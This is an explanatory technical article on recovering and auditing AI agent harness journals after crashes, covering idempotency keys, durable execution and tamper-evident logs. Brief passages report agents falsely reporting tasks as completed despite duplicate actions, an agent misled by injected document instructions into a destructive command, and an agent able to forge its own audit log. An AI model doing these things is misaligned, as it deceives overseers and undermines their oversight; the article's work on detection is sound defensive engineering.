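Replay cannot determine what happened to the shop's deletion because the harness and the database keep separate records. A database avoids this problem for its own tables because it controls both the log and the pages, but a harness controls only its journal. The harness can't make an email and the record of that email succeed or fail together, and the email has no sequence number that the harness can check after a crash.

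### Intention, effect and result

The harness records an intended outside action before it takes effect and records the result afterward. Suppose the shop's agent asks a payment service to refund a customer $40 for a lamp, and the harness forces each record to disk before continuing.

| When the machine stops | Journal after the restart | Did the customer get the refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harness records the intention | No entry | No |
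| Between the intention and the effect | Intention only | No |
| Between the effect and the result | Intention only | Yes |
| After the harness records the result | Intention and result | Yes |

The journal looks the same whether the harness crashes just before the refund or just after it. A faster harness shortens the time between the refund and the journal entries before and after it, but cannot eliminate these gaps, because no single write covers both the harness's disk and the payment service's database.

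If a harness records only its intentions, the journal lists every action it set out to take, including some that never happened, but not their outcomes. If it records only results, every entry describes a finished action, but a refund that went through just before a crash leaves no entry. If an auditor can have only one of these records, the intention is more useful because it identifies an action to investigate even when the result is missing.

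The order in which a program writes records and takes actions also affects what it can safely do after a restart. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes two modes for running a workflow step. By default, the software begins saving a start record and runs the step without waiting for the save to finish. If a crash interrupts the step, it runs again, so a customer may get two refunds. In the other mode, the software waits until the start record is saved, and after a crash it reports an interruption instead of repeating the step. AWS recommends this mode for payments, with retries turned off, and states in a warning that the step then runs exactly once. That claim is too strong, because if a crash happens between the start record and the payment, the step never runs.

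### What could have happened after "call sent"

A harness may write "call sent" just before or just after it sends a call. If the shop's harness wrote record 4 before sending, the call may never have left the machine. If the shop uses PostgreSQL and its logs survive, each possible history would leave different evidence.

| History | Database server's logs | Old orders in the test database |
|---|---|---|
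| The call never left the machine | No trace of the call | Still there |
| The call arrived and failed | An error message, or deletions without a commit record | Still there |
| The call succeeded in the test database | A committed deletion there | Gone |
| The call succeeded in the production database | A committed deletion there at about the time of record 4 | Still there |

If the call did not succeed in production, the auditor has to look for another cause of the empty orders table. It is hard to tell whether the call failed or was never sent, because the crash may have destroyed the last lines of the server's message log, but neither would have removed an order.

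The staff should collect this evidence before anyone sends the call again. A second deletion could empty the production table even if the first did not, and it would also remove any orders placed since. They should also check that the first call is no longer running, because a database on another machine may still be processing the deletion after the harness has restarted. Finding the orders in place a few seconds later is therefore weak evidence that the deletion failed.

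### Asking the service

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposes that a harness check whether an action took effect before retrying it. The check only reads data and returns true, false or unknown. The harness repeats the call only if the check returns false. The check has to cover the whole intended result, because a customer's record may exist without the "active" status that the agent was supposed to set. In 300 simulated runs with one small model, the method reduced duplicate actions without noticeably reducing the number of tasks the agent completed.

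The service has to offer a way to look up recent actions, and the results have to be up to date. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. A hidden ledger recorded what each service had actually done. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request took effect after a 90-second delay, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

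Suppose the shop's refund request times out at 14:00:00, and the payment service takes 20 seconds to list a new refund. The agent checks at 14:01:00, finds nothing and sends the request again. The first request takes effect at 14:01:30, and the customer receives $80. If the first request had never arrived, the agent would have seen the same things, and sending it again would have been right.

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this. Let T be the time within which the agent always finishes the task if the first request never arrived, λ the delay before the service shows a change, and δ the time a slow request needs to take effect, with T and δ counted from the timeout. The agent is certain to cause a duplicate if

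δ > T + λ

because it resends before it can see any difference between the two cases. In the example, 90 is greater than 60 + 20. Checking becomes safe if the service guarantees that no request takes effect later than some limit Δ after the timeout. The agent can then wait for Δ + λ and check. In Li's tests, assuming a limit of 120 seconds was enough for the 90-second delay and raised the share of runs without missing or duplicate actions from 39% to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, assuming a limit of an hour achieved only 84%.

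An unreliable check can be worse than none. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of actions when a service let them check whether a request had taken effect, because they trusted an answer that didn't yet include the slow request. They duplicated 13% when the service offered no check and they usually asked a simulated human operator who knew the truth. The agents also rarely noticed their mistakes, and reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

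### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, as with setting the lamp stock to 5. A service can make other requests idempotent by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request and reuses for every retry. The service stores the key with the outcome and, if the same key arrives again, returns that outcome without repeating the action. Similarly, database recovery uses a page's sequence number to determine whether a change has already been applied.

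The payment company Stripe accepts such keys. According to its *Idempotent requests*, Stripe stores the first response under the key, even if that response is a server error, and returns it for every repeat. Stripe can delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, so a harness that restarts more than a day later can't rely on them. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* adds that no response is stored if a request fails before processing begins, for instance because a parameter is missing. Each service sets its own rules for now. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, proposes a common format for web requests, but it was still a draft in October 2026.

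Keys solved most of the problem in Li's tests. When every service accepted them, agents used them in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Keys also helped when the network delivered one request twice. In that case the agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to check, so only a key attached in advance can prevent the duplicate. The remaining failures came from careless use. Among retries of slow requests, none of the 432 that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Duplicates did result from 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, and from both retries sent with a new key the agent had made up.

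The harness should therefore choose the key itself and write it into the intention record before sending anything. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's name, the type of action, its content and the current time period. A harness that recomputed such a key after a crash could get a different one if a new period had begun. If the shop meant to give the same customer two refunds of the same amount within one period, both would get the same key, and the service would ignore the second.

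Some client libraries retry failed requests without reporting the retries to the program that called them. When Li added a layer that did this, the share of runs without missing or duplicate actions fell from 72% to 50%. The layer could retry up to three times, so a journal written above it might show one call when the service had received four.

### The outbox and compensating actions

The outbox pattern suits an application that has to change its own database and also notify somebody. Suppose the shop's agent cancels an order and the customer should get an email. In one transaction, the application marks the order as cancelled and adds the email to an outbox table. A separate program reads that table, sends each email and marks it as sent. Because the cancellation and the outbox entry commit together, the database can't contain a cancellation without an entry for its email, or an entry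 for a cancellation that was rolled back. The auditor therefore has an intention record that always agrees with the order.

With an outbox, an action can still take effect without its result being recorded, because the sending program can crash after sending an email but before marking it as sent. It will then send the email again. The receiving system has to recognise the repeat, usually by a message number, but a customer's inbox will normally show both emails.

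If an action should not have happened, a compensating action may reverse its effect. *Idempotence at scale* gives the example of a program that books a flight and a hotel, then fails to charge the card, so it cancels the hotel and then the flight. This works only if the other side offers a cancellation, a refund or some other reversal, and nobody can take back an email that a customer has read. The reversal is also an outside action with the same two gaps, so a crash can leave a refund in doubt, as it can a charge.

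An outside party may see both the mistake and the correction, unlike the users of a recovering database. For this reason, Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. The shop could restore its orders from a backup, but the journal should still record the deletion and the restoration, since staff may have missed shipments in between.

### Durable execution and "exactly once"

Durable execution systems such as Temporal and Restate handle much of this bookkeeping. A developer writes a task as ordinary code and puts each outside action in a separate step. The system stores the result of each step. After a crash, it reruns the code from the beginning but uses the stored results instead of repeating finished steps, much as ActiveGraph reuses recorded model responses.

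According to Restate's *Key Concepts*, a request runs "exactly once regardless of failures". This guarantee covers the recorded outcome but not every outside effect. Temporal's *Activity Definition* is more precise. With retries on, the system records a step as completed exactly once, but the step's code may run several times. If a worker charges a customer and crashes before reporting back, the history contains no completion and Temporal runs the step again. Turning retries off limits the step to at most one run, according to a Temporal forum answer, *Execution Guarantees of Activities*.

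Two attempts can even overlap. Restate warns that if it loses its connection to a running step, it starts a new attempt while the old one continues. It discards the old attempt's result, but any request the old attempt sends still takes effect. An auditor therefore cannot infer from one completion in such a system's history that the service received only one request.

"Exactly once" can be literally true if the step changes a database that helps with the bookkeeping. DBOS, another durable execution system, writes its record of a step in the same database transaction as the step's changes, according to DBOS's *Transactional Execution*, so neither can survive without the other. Restate offers three methods for databases:

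- The program reads a row's version number and updates the row only if that number has not changed.
- The database stores an idempotency key in the same transaction as the update.
- The database prepares the transaction but waits to commit until Restate has recorded that it is ready, a procedure known as two-phase commit.

If the shop's deletion had carried a key that the database stored in the same transaction, the auditor could have looked for that key. Finding it would have shown that the deletion committed, and in which database.

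### LogAct

*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) argues that established recovery methods fit agents badly. A write-ahead log assumes that each change has a known structure and can be redone or undone in a known way, but many agents act by running whatever code the model just wrote. A replicated state machine is a group of computers that run the same commands in the same order, each on its own full copy of the data, so that one can replace another. An agent instead changes services it shares with others, and repeating its commands would change them again. Durable workflows, in the paper's view, require a developer to lay out the steps in advance with a compensating action for each, while an agent chooses its steps as it goes.

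The objection to durable workflows seems partly overstated. A workflow can be a loop that asks a model for the next step and stores the answer, and Restate lists AI agents' memory among the things to keep in its storage. But the lack of an undo is still an obstacle, because nobody can prepare a compensating action for code the model hasn't written yet.

In LogAct, a system built at Meta, an agent consists of several programs that communicate through a durable shared log. One program asks the model for an action and logs it as an intention. After a commit record appears in the log, another program, the executor, carries out the action and logs the result. The log holds at most one intention in progress at a time, so a crash should leave at most one action in doubt.

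When the executor restarts, it adds a special record to the log instead of repeating that action. The record prompts the model to propose new actions to examine the situation and then finish or undo the work. The developers concede that this cannot guarantee a clean result, because the model may misjudge the situation. The old executor may still be running on another machine, so either the new one must cut off its access to the services or the services must tolerate repeated calls.

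In the main recovery test, an agent had to compute checksums for 2,000 folders. The researchers stopped one unusually slow run after the agent had finished 1,184 of them. A recovery agent examined the log and the output in 31 seconds and found that the original code listed files inefficiently. It rewrote the code to run 290 times as fast and finished the other 816 folders in 0.36 seconds.

This is a single run of an easy case. Repeating a checksum does no harm, and the recovery agent could read in the log what the first agent had been trying to do, then count lines in the output file to see how far the work had got. Recovery would be harder if it was unclear whether a refund had gone through, because the agent would depend on the information the payment service could provide.

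Logging added little storage or time. A 30-second programming task produced about 80 KB of log, of which 70 KB was the agent's standing instructions, and most of the 30 seconds was spent waiting for the model. In another test, six agents added type annotations to a large Python codebase while a supervising agent read their logs and passed on useful findings. They completed 17% more files in the same time than six unsupervised agents and used 41% fewer tokens. This result shows a benefit of reading logs during a run, but it is not evidence about recovery.

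### L3M

*L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that records every effect before it happens. A single process writes the log. It uses the existing records to work out what the agent has to do next, stores that decision, and only then starts the model call, tool call or message. If the machine stops, the next process reads the log and closes whatever was open, just as it would after a user's interruption.

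Eisenach and colleagues state that this recovers the conversation but not the state of the outside world. Performing an action and recording its result are still separate operations, so a crash between them can leave a call that the service must reconcile with its own records or be able to repeat safely. Their computer-checked proofs cover several properties of the harness, including that it starts each required action only once, but not what a service does with a request.

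In L3M, the harness saves a file's old contents before a tool changes it, so a user can later rewind the agent and its files to an earlier point. A rewind adds a record to the log and keeps the earlier ones, preserving the history for an auditor. Rewinding does not undo effects outside the machine, such as a web request or code pushed to another server.

If the shop had used L3M, its log would have shown the deletion as an open call, and the harness would have closed it as interrupted on restart. An auditor could not conclude from that closing record that the deletion failed, because the harness would have written the same record even if every order had already been deleted.

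### Proposals for identifiers that services share

In *Tracking State Footprints* (2027; first published October 2026), Mraz, Şerban and colleagues propose that agents and outside services share more of this bookkeeping. They divide the data a task touches into three groups: the agent's own context and files, the plan kept by the program that coordinates the agents, and outside systems. A task's footprint is everything it reads or writes across all three. They have not built the recovery system they describe, and their experiments on four coding tasks concern conflicts between agents working at the same time.

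Every task would carry a transaction identifier and pass it to every system it used. The coordinating program would derive idempotency keys from the identifier and keep a ledger of compensating actions for effects that it could not roll back. It would also log every model output and tool response. The keys depend on this log because, if the program asked the model again after a crash, the model might propose a different call, and the old key would no longer match what the agent was trying to do.

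Outside services would have to change more. Mraz and colleagues want them to accept the identifier and be able to reverse everything done under it. Services would also hold each change as tentative until the sender confirmed it, or offer a compensating action. A sender could make a change conditional on data that the task had read earlier. Services would declare whether each operation was read-only, repeatable or reversible, and provide lightweight, separate copies of their data where agents could experiment. They would also report when a change was durable and visible, not just acknowledge the request.

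In the shop, a tentative deletion would have expired after the crash unless the harness had already confirmed it. The confirmation could also be lost, but the harness could safely resend it if the database recognised the identifier. Long tasks make this harder because the database would have to hold tentative changes for hours while other people used the same tables. Mraz and colleagues leave open how long a service should wait before cancelling such a change, and when an agent should repair a half-finished task instead of rolling it back.

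## How hashes and changing keys make alterations detectable

An idempotency key or an intention record helps an auditor only if nobody has edited it since the harness wrote it. Whoever controls the shop's machine can edit or delete the journal, and cryptography can't stop them, but it can make the altered journal fail a check. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that preventing deletion takes hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

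### A hash chain over four records

In a hash chain, the harness stores a fingerprint with each record and computes it from the record and the previous fingerprint:

h(i) = H(record(i), h(i−1))

H is a cryptographic hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The fingerprint h(4) therefore depends on all four of the shop's records and on their order.

Suppose an administrator changes "approved" to "refused" in record 3, so that the agent appears to have ignored a human. An auditor checks each record by hashing it together with the previous record's stored fingerprint and comparing the result with the record's own stored fingerprint. Whether this check reveals the change depends on how much else the administrator changed.

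| Change | Check of record 3 | Check of record 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Record 3 only | Fails, because the new text does not give h(3) | Passes, because record 4 and the old h(3) still give h(4) |
| Record 3 and h(3) | Passes | Fails, because the new h(3) does not lead to h(4) |
| Record 3, h(3) and h(4) | Passes | Passes |
| Removal of record 4 and h(4) | Passes | Nothing is left to check |

A hash chain reveals an altered record only if the forger doesn't recompute the hashes that follow it. Computing a hash requires no secret, so a short program can rewrite all of them, however long the journal is. Deleting records from the end is even easier. Each hash covers only what came before it, so the remaining records still form a valid chain.

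An anchor reduces both problems by giving somebody outside the shop a copy of h(4) in advance. The administrator can't change that copy, and no altered version of the four records will match it.

Comparing hashes can also produce false alarms. Two programs may write the same record with its fields in a different order or its numbers in a different notation, and the hashes will then differ although nobody has tampered with the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by using deterministic CBOR, a binary format that fixes the order of the fields and the notation for numbers.

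### Keys that the harness erases

A message authentication code (MAC) on each fingerprint would stop a forger who lacks the key. But an intruder who takes over the machine running the harness will probably find the key there and can then recompute every MAC from record 1 onwards.

The remedy is to replace the key after each record and erase the old one:

k(i+1) = F(k(i))

F is a one-way function, such as a cryptographic hash. Anyone with k(3) can compute k(4), but nobody can feasibly work back from k(4) to k(3). The scheme of Schneier and Kelsey, applied to the shop, would work as follows:

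1. Before the first record, the harness generates a random key k(1) and sends it securely to a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For each record, the harness computes the fingerprint h(i) and a MAC of that fingerprint with the key k(i).
3. It computes k(i+1) and overwrites k(i).

The trusted machine can compute all the later keys from k(1) and check every MAC. An intruder who takes over the shop's machine after record 4 finds k(5) and can write convincing records from number 5 onwards, but changing record 3 without detection would require a MAC made with k(3), which no longer exists on the machine. This protection of earlier records is called forward integrity. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), credit Bellare and Yee with defining it for audit logs in 1997. Bellare and Yee's scheme changes the key once per time period, while Schneier and Kelsey's changes it after every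 record.

Records written after an intrusion cannot be trusted, because the intruder can make the machine write anything, with valid MACs. An auditor may not know when the intrusion happened, and therefore where the trustworthy part of the journal ends. An agent that can run commands under the harness's account may also be able to read the current key, which would let it forge later records as an intruder could.

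Schneier and Kelsey note that the newest record is not protected if an intruder gets in before the machine has replaced the key. An agent's tool call may itself let an intruder in, for instance by running a malicious file from the web. The harness should therefore record the call, replace the key, and only then send the call.

The scheme also depends on the old keys being gone. Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice* (2023), describe secure erasure as an assumption that is hard to meet in practice. A nightly backup or a saved copy of a virtual machine could easily contain an old key. If the shop kept a copy of k(1), it could rewrite the whole journal, so the scheme gives outsiders less protection against the shop than it gives the shop against intruders.

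Schneier and Kelsey considered their method useful only where a machine has no constant, reliable connection to a safe place, since a machine with one could send each record there as it wrote it. They had in mind devices like electronic wallets that connect to a bank's computer now and then. A harness whose model runs in a data centre needs a working connection at every step, so it could often send its records to a safe place too. Changing keys are then most useful for records not yet sent.

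### Why one valid MAC is not enough

Schneier and Kelsey's scheme also lets a partly trusted reader check a journal while it is still on the untrusted machine. The reader checks the hash chain and asks the trusted machine to verify only the last MAC. They argued that a correct MAC on one fingerprint authenticates all the records before it, since the fingerprint depends on all of them.

Ma and Tsudik found that the reader's shortcut fails after an intrusion. Someone who has the current key can alter earlier records and still put a valid MAC on the end of the chain. The altered records would no longer match their own MACs, but the shortcut doesn't check those. The trusted machine would discover the changes once it received the journal and checked every MAC. Until then the reader could be working from false records, a problem Ma and Tsudik call delayed detection. Checking every MAC takes little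 computation for a journal as small as an agent's, so an auditor has no good reason to take the shortcut.

The trusted machine receives the first key before any record exists. That key shows that there should be a journal, so an intruder who deletes the whole file can't claim there never was one. To close the journal, the harness writes a final record and erases its last key. After that, nobody who breaks in can alter or extend the journal without detection. The shop's journal has no closing record. One would expect this after a crash, but an intruder could also have caused it by stopping the harness or cutting off the end of the journal.

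### A tag that covers the whole journal

Changing keys don't reveal that records are missing from the end of a journal that was never closed. If an intruder deletes records 3 and 4, records 1 and 2 still have valid MACs, and the trusted machine has no expected count to check them against. Ma and Tsudik think this kind of tampering is likely, since the newest records show how the intruder got in.

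They replaced the separate MACs with a single tag that covers every record so far:

a(i) = H(a(i−1), MAC of record(i) with key k(i))

After each record, the harness computes the new tag, replaces the key, and erases the old tag and the record's own MAC. An intruder who arrives after record 4 finds four records, the tag a(4) and the key k(5). To pass off a journal that ends at record 2, the intruder would need a(2). The intruder can't work it out from a(4), because H is one-way, and can't compute it afresh without k(1) and k(2), which the harness has erased. The intruder can still add records and update a(4) to cover them, or destroy a(4), but has no valid tag for the shortened journal.

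Old backups can again defeat the check. If a backup made just after record 2 includes the tag a(2), anyone who restores it gets a shorter journal that passes. A crash can also leave a tag that doesn't match the newest records, which is hard to distinguish from tampering.

An auditor needs the entire journal to check the single tag and, if the check fails, cannot tell which record is wrong. Keeping the individual MACs would let the auditor locate the change, but anyone could then combine the first two into a valid a(2), because combining them requires no key. Ma and Tsudik had to extend their scheme to prevent this.

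Since anyone who can check a MAC can also make one, the harness keeps two tags with different starting keys. Auditors get one starting key and a trusted server keeps the other. A dishonest auditor could alter the journal without other auditors detecting it, but the server could still detect the change.

A second version uses digital signatures, so a dishonest auditor can't forge the journal. Ma and Tsudik timed three variants on an ordinary laptop of the period. The fastest took 5.55 milliseconds to sign a record and change the key, and about 21 seconds to verify 10,000 records. That might be too slow for a busy web server's log, but not for an agent's journal.

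### Proving one record out of eight

The methods so far require an auditor to read the journal from the beginning. That is inconvenient when the journal is long, and sometimes the shop can't allow it. Suppose the harness has written eight records, several containing customers' addresses, and the shop's insurer wants to confirm only the approval in record 3.

The harness builds a Merkle tree by hashing each record separately, then hashing the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains.

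| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| One record each | L1, L2, L3, L4, L5, L6, L7, L8 |
| Two records each | L12 = H(L1, L2), L34 = H(L3, L4), L56 = H(L5, L6), L78 = H(L7, L8) |
| Four records each | L1234 = H(L12, L34), L5678 = H(L56, L78) |
| Root | H(L1234, L5678) |

Assume the insurer already has the root from a source it trusts. The shop hands over record 3 and three other values: L4, L12 and L5678. This is an inclusion proof, and the insurer checks it in four steps:

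1. Hash record 3 to get L3.
2. Hash L3 with L4 to get L34.
3. Hash L12 with L34 to get L1234.
4. Hash L1234 with L5678 and compare the result with the root.

If the shop had changed a word in record 3, the insurer would compute a different L3 and therefore different values at every later step. To pass the check, the shop would have to find substitute values that lead to the same root, which nobody can feasibly do with a sound hash function. Doubling the number of records adds only one value to the proof, so a proof for about a million records has 20 values.

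The proof shows that record 3 was in the tree, but the tree could also contain a second record in which the same person withdrew the approval. A fingerprint also doesn't hide a predictable record very well. The insurer receives L4, so it could hash the words "Call sent" and check whether the result matches L4.

A related check, the consistency proof, shows that a longer version of a journal contains an earlier version unchanged. Suppose an auditor noted the root, L1234, when the journal had four records. The journal now has eight records and a new root, and the shop supplies the hash L5678. The auditor hashes L1234 with L5678. If the result equals the new root, the journal still contains the first four records, with the same content and in the same order.

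The proof needs more values when the earlier version doesn't fill a whole branch. If the earlier version had six records, its root would be H(L1234, L56), and the shop would supply L1234, L56 and L78. The auditor would hash L1234 with L56 to rebuild the old root, then hash L56 with L78 to get L5678, and hash L1234 with L5678 to rebuild the new root. If the shop had dropped or edited any of the six records, it could not find three values that produce both roots.

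According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, Certificate Transparency, a 2013 standard for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, established inclusion proofs as a way to audit append-only logs. Both kinds of proof need a root that the auditor has obtained independently. If the shop supplies both the root and the records, it can forge records and build a new tree over them.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

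Bindschaedler and colleagues combine these methods in the Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code that sits between an agent and its tools. It stores each action as one event with eight fields.

| Field | Content for the shop's deletion |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool call the model proposed, with its arguments |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic checks that ran, their verdicts and the version of the policy |
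| Human approval | Who approved the call, when, and the text that person saw |
| Execution | The exact command as the harness sent it |
| Effects | The database's response, or the change in the data |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the sources the agent had consulted, and whether it was working in test or production |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program, the code around its tools, and its add-ons |
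| Delegation provenance | Which agent passed on the task, the matching event in that agent's log, and the authority it granted |

This covers most of what an investigator needs, but the event contains only hashes of the sources in the model's input, so somebody must keep the sources themselves. The recorder omits the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. The recorder would have logged the missing database name twice, in the execution field and in the environment entry. The environment entry deserves less trust, because if the harness filled it in from a settings file that labels the production database "test", the event would repeat the mistake.

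An event that records both the intention and the effect of a call can't be complete until the call returns, so a harness using this format would still need to record the intention separately before each call.

Each event includes the hash of the one before it. After a set number of events, an epoch, the recorder builds a Merkle tree over them and links its root M(t) to the previous epoch:

R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))

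For the first epoch, a block of zeros replaces R(t−1). If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next R is no longer consistent with the R before it. In the main tests an epoch had 100 events, so the shop's four records would not have filled one. The recorder would not yet have built a tree, and only the hash chain would have protected the records.

The recorder can encrypt the content of events and store it separately from the hashes. Each event then has its own encryption key, so an operator can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that this works only if the auditor settles for those three keys. An auditor who can compel the operator to hand over an epoch's key can read every event in that epoch.

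Recording an event with the full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain JSON log. In replays of five real SWE-agent runs, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event. None of these delays would noticeably slow an agent.

Researchers tested detection by altering a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two events. They altered the log itself in three ways and also created forks, in which two versions of the log share a beginning and then diverge.

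| Alteration | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Full system with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain did not detect an alteration at one of the ten positions, the final event, because no later event contained its hash. The Merkle tree detected this alteration too, because it stored the hash of every event when the epoch ended. Detecting a fork required an anchor, since each version of the journal is consistent on its own.

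These percentages apply to a fairly unskilled forger. The 90% figure implies that the test program left the later hashes unchanged, because a forger who recomputed them would have passed the chain check every time. A forger who controlled the whole machine could also rebuild the Merkle trees. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that the rates hold only under their assumptions about the surviving evidence, and that after an intrusion, detecting that the end of the journal has been removed requires copies on another machine.

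They also compared text searches of the plain log with structured queries for finding the causes of simulated incidents. In one scenario, malicious instructions in a document had misled an agent, and the investigator wanted the policy check on the resulting destructive command. A text search returned 79 events, one of them correct, while a query on the policy field returned only the correct event. When the investigator looked for who had delegated the action, text search returned 13 events, again with one correct, and the structured query returned one. In another scenario, an agent had worked on the wrong environment. A text search for "staging" returned two events, while a query on the environment field returned only the relevant one.

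The improvement comes from the separate fields, not the cryptography, because the version with fields but no hashes did equally well. The researchers wrote the queries and planted the incidents themselves, and they compared against plain text search, which is a weaker baseline than a mature logging product. Still, an investigator with 17,600 actions to read, as at Hugging Face, would gain a lot from being able to retrieve every command that reached production.

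Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. The link between epochs makes a missing epoch detectable, but if an action reaches a tool without passing through the recorder, the log contains no event for it, and the chain and the trees still verify.

### When sealing failed in journald

A sound method can also fail because of the program that applies it. Many Linux distributions install journald, the logging component of the system software systemd. Its sealing feature can protect log files with changing keys. Journald adds a MAC to each new stretch of the log and replaces its key at fixed intervals, for example every 15 minutes. An administrator keeps a verification key on another machine. After a break-in, the administrator copies the log to that machine and checks it there.

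Dörre and Ottenhues analysed this feature in 2023 and found that three guarantees failed:

- Integrity of old entries: an intruder could change entries from before the break-in, and the check would still succeed.
- Detection of a missing end: an intruder could shorten the sealed log without causing an error.
- Correct search results: when an administrator displayed only selected entries, the list could omit some or include others that did not belong there, although the check had succeeded.

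Dörre and Ottenhues traced the failures to the gap between the mathematical model and the much more complicated program, not to the key-generation scheme or the MAC. The proofs treated the log as a plain sequence of records, but the real files also had timestamps, search indexes and special cases for restarts. The checking program did not verify everything about the files that an administrator would rely on. The researchers defined security for the whole system, sketched a proof that a corrected version would meet that definition, and ran a program that demonstrated forgery against the existing version.

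Dörre and Ottenhues reported their findings in January 2023, and in March the maintainers denied that any of them was a security vulnerability. Two public databases of software flaws repeat this denial and mark the findings as disputed, in NVD's *CVE-2023-31439 Detail*, on changes to old entries, and OSV's *CVE-2023-31438* (2023), on the missing end. The two sides may have disagreed partly because nobody had defined what sealing should achieve. The manual stated only that it "may be used to protect journal files from unnoticed alteration". An undetected change to an old entry seems to fail that standard, whether or not it counts as a vulnerability.

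According to the release notes for systemd 255, journald now seals exactly once per interval and marks new files so that the checking program can tell them from older ones. This matches part of the fix that Dörre and Ottenhues had recommended for the missing end. Dörre later wrote that additional checks had resolved both that problem and the changes to old entries, and recommended checking the search indexes more thoroughly to address the remaining problem. But the Linux distribution Debian still lists the altered-entries flaw as unfixed in version 262 on its page *CVE-2023-31439*, with the urgency "unimportant". That page may be out of date, so an administrator who relies on sealing should test the installed version.

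Even without these flaws, journald's sealing would suit an agent's journal badly. An intruder who breaks in partway through an interval gets that interval's key and can rewrite every entry since the interval began. Dörre and Ottenhues treat this as outside the feature's purpose, and losing fifteen minutes of records may be acceptable for a server that is broken into once every few years. But the shop's agent could have received its task, proposed the deletion and sent it within a minute, so all four records would have depended on one key that was still on the machine.

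## Telling a crash from a deliberate deletion

Changing the key after every record would close the fifteen-minute gap in journald's sealing, but the harness would still need a rule for a journal whose last records are missing or damaged. Database recovery accepts such a log. The University of Washington's *Lecture 16* explains that a machine can stop at any moment and its disk may miss some writes. An auditor who follows the same rule will also accept a journal whose last records somebody deliberately deleted.

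Schneier and Kelsey said their method makes entries from before a break-in "impossible to undetectably modify or destroy". In 2017, Erik-Oliver Blass and Guevara Noubir showed that this does not hold for the newest entries if the intruder also crashes the machine. Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019), in *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*, explain that the result applied to every secure logging scheme of the time, including those of Bellare and Yee and of Ma and Tsudik.

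These schemes detect a missing ending by comparing the journal with other data on the machine, such as the current key or a tag that covers every record. A crash can destroy that data too. When a harness replaces a key, for example, the operating system may delete the old key from the disk before it writes the new one. If the machine crashes in between, the verifier finds a short journal and no key, as it might after a deliberate deletion.

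If a verifier treats every failed check as tampering, ordinary crashes set off false alarms, and administrators already get too many of those, according to *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022). But a verifier that always blames a crash will miss real tampering, and the paper cites a finding that analysts saw signs of log tampering in 72% of attack investigations. Records can also go missing without a crash or an intruder. According to *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), tamper-evident systems often drop large numbers of records under heavy load. Some new designs leave the problem unsolved. *Traceable World State* (2026), for example, describes a hash-chained log for robots but puts recovery from an interrupted final write outside its scope.

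### The records a verifier must write off

Blass and Noubir introduced two quantities that make the problem precise, and Avizheh and colleagues use them too. The first, cs (for "cache size"), is the largest number of records that a normal crash can lose. The second is the expendable set, the records whose absence a verifier has to accept after a crash. If the last record in the file is number n′, the expendable set runs from

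n′ − cs + 1 to n′ + cs

If the last record is number 1,000 and cs is 50, records 951 to 1,050 are in doubt. Those before 1,000 may be missing because an operating system can save records out of order, so number 1,000 may have reached the disk when number 970 did not. Records after 1,000 may have existed only in memory. A crash can't explain the loss of record 940, or a journal that ends at 1,000 if other evidence shows it once reached 1,060. A record inside the range that is present and passes its check is still good evidence.

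The value of cs depends on the caches in the operating system, the file system and the drive. Avizheh and colleagues estimated it for a desktop computer that could receive about 500 records a second before dropping any. Data could wait in memory for 30 seconds, so they set cs at 15,000, which puts 30,000 records in doubt. Under the same conditions, a harness that wrote two records a second would have a cs of 60, still more than enough to cover all four of the shop's records.

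Underestimating how many entries a crash can lose makes an ordinary crash look like tampering, while overestimating it lets an intruder delete more entries without being detected. A drive that confirms writes before storing them permanently can lose more entries than estimated, so a verifier who trusted it could wrongly accuse the operator of tampering.

### Scattering and restoring records

Blass and Noubir's 2017 defence, SLiC, hides which records are the newest. A crash destroys recent records, so an intruder who wants a deletion to pass for a crash has to remove only recent ones. SLiC encrypts each record and puts it at a position chosen with a secret seed, moving whatever was there to the end of the file. The file starts with dummy records (32,768 in one test), so even the first real record's position is hidden. A verifier who knows the starting key and seed can retrace every move and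 put the records back in order.

Suppose a crash could lose only the newest 50 of 1,000 records. A record picked at random has a 5% chance of being one of those 50, and two records picked this way have about a 0.25% chance of both being among them. The protection is therefore probabilistic, which van der Veeken (2018), in *Constructing a Confidential, Authenticated, Forward Secure and Offline Logging Scheme*, considers much weaker than protection that relies on a computation nobody can feasibly carry out.

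SLiC needs two disk writes per record instead of one, and nobody can search the file without first decrypting and reordering it. It would probably be impractical for a harness that resumes sessions from its own journal.

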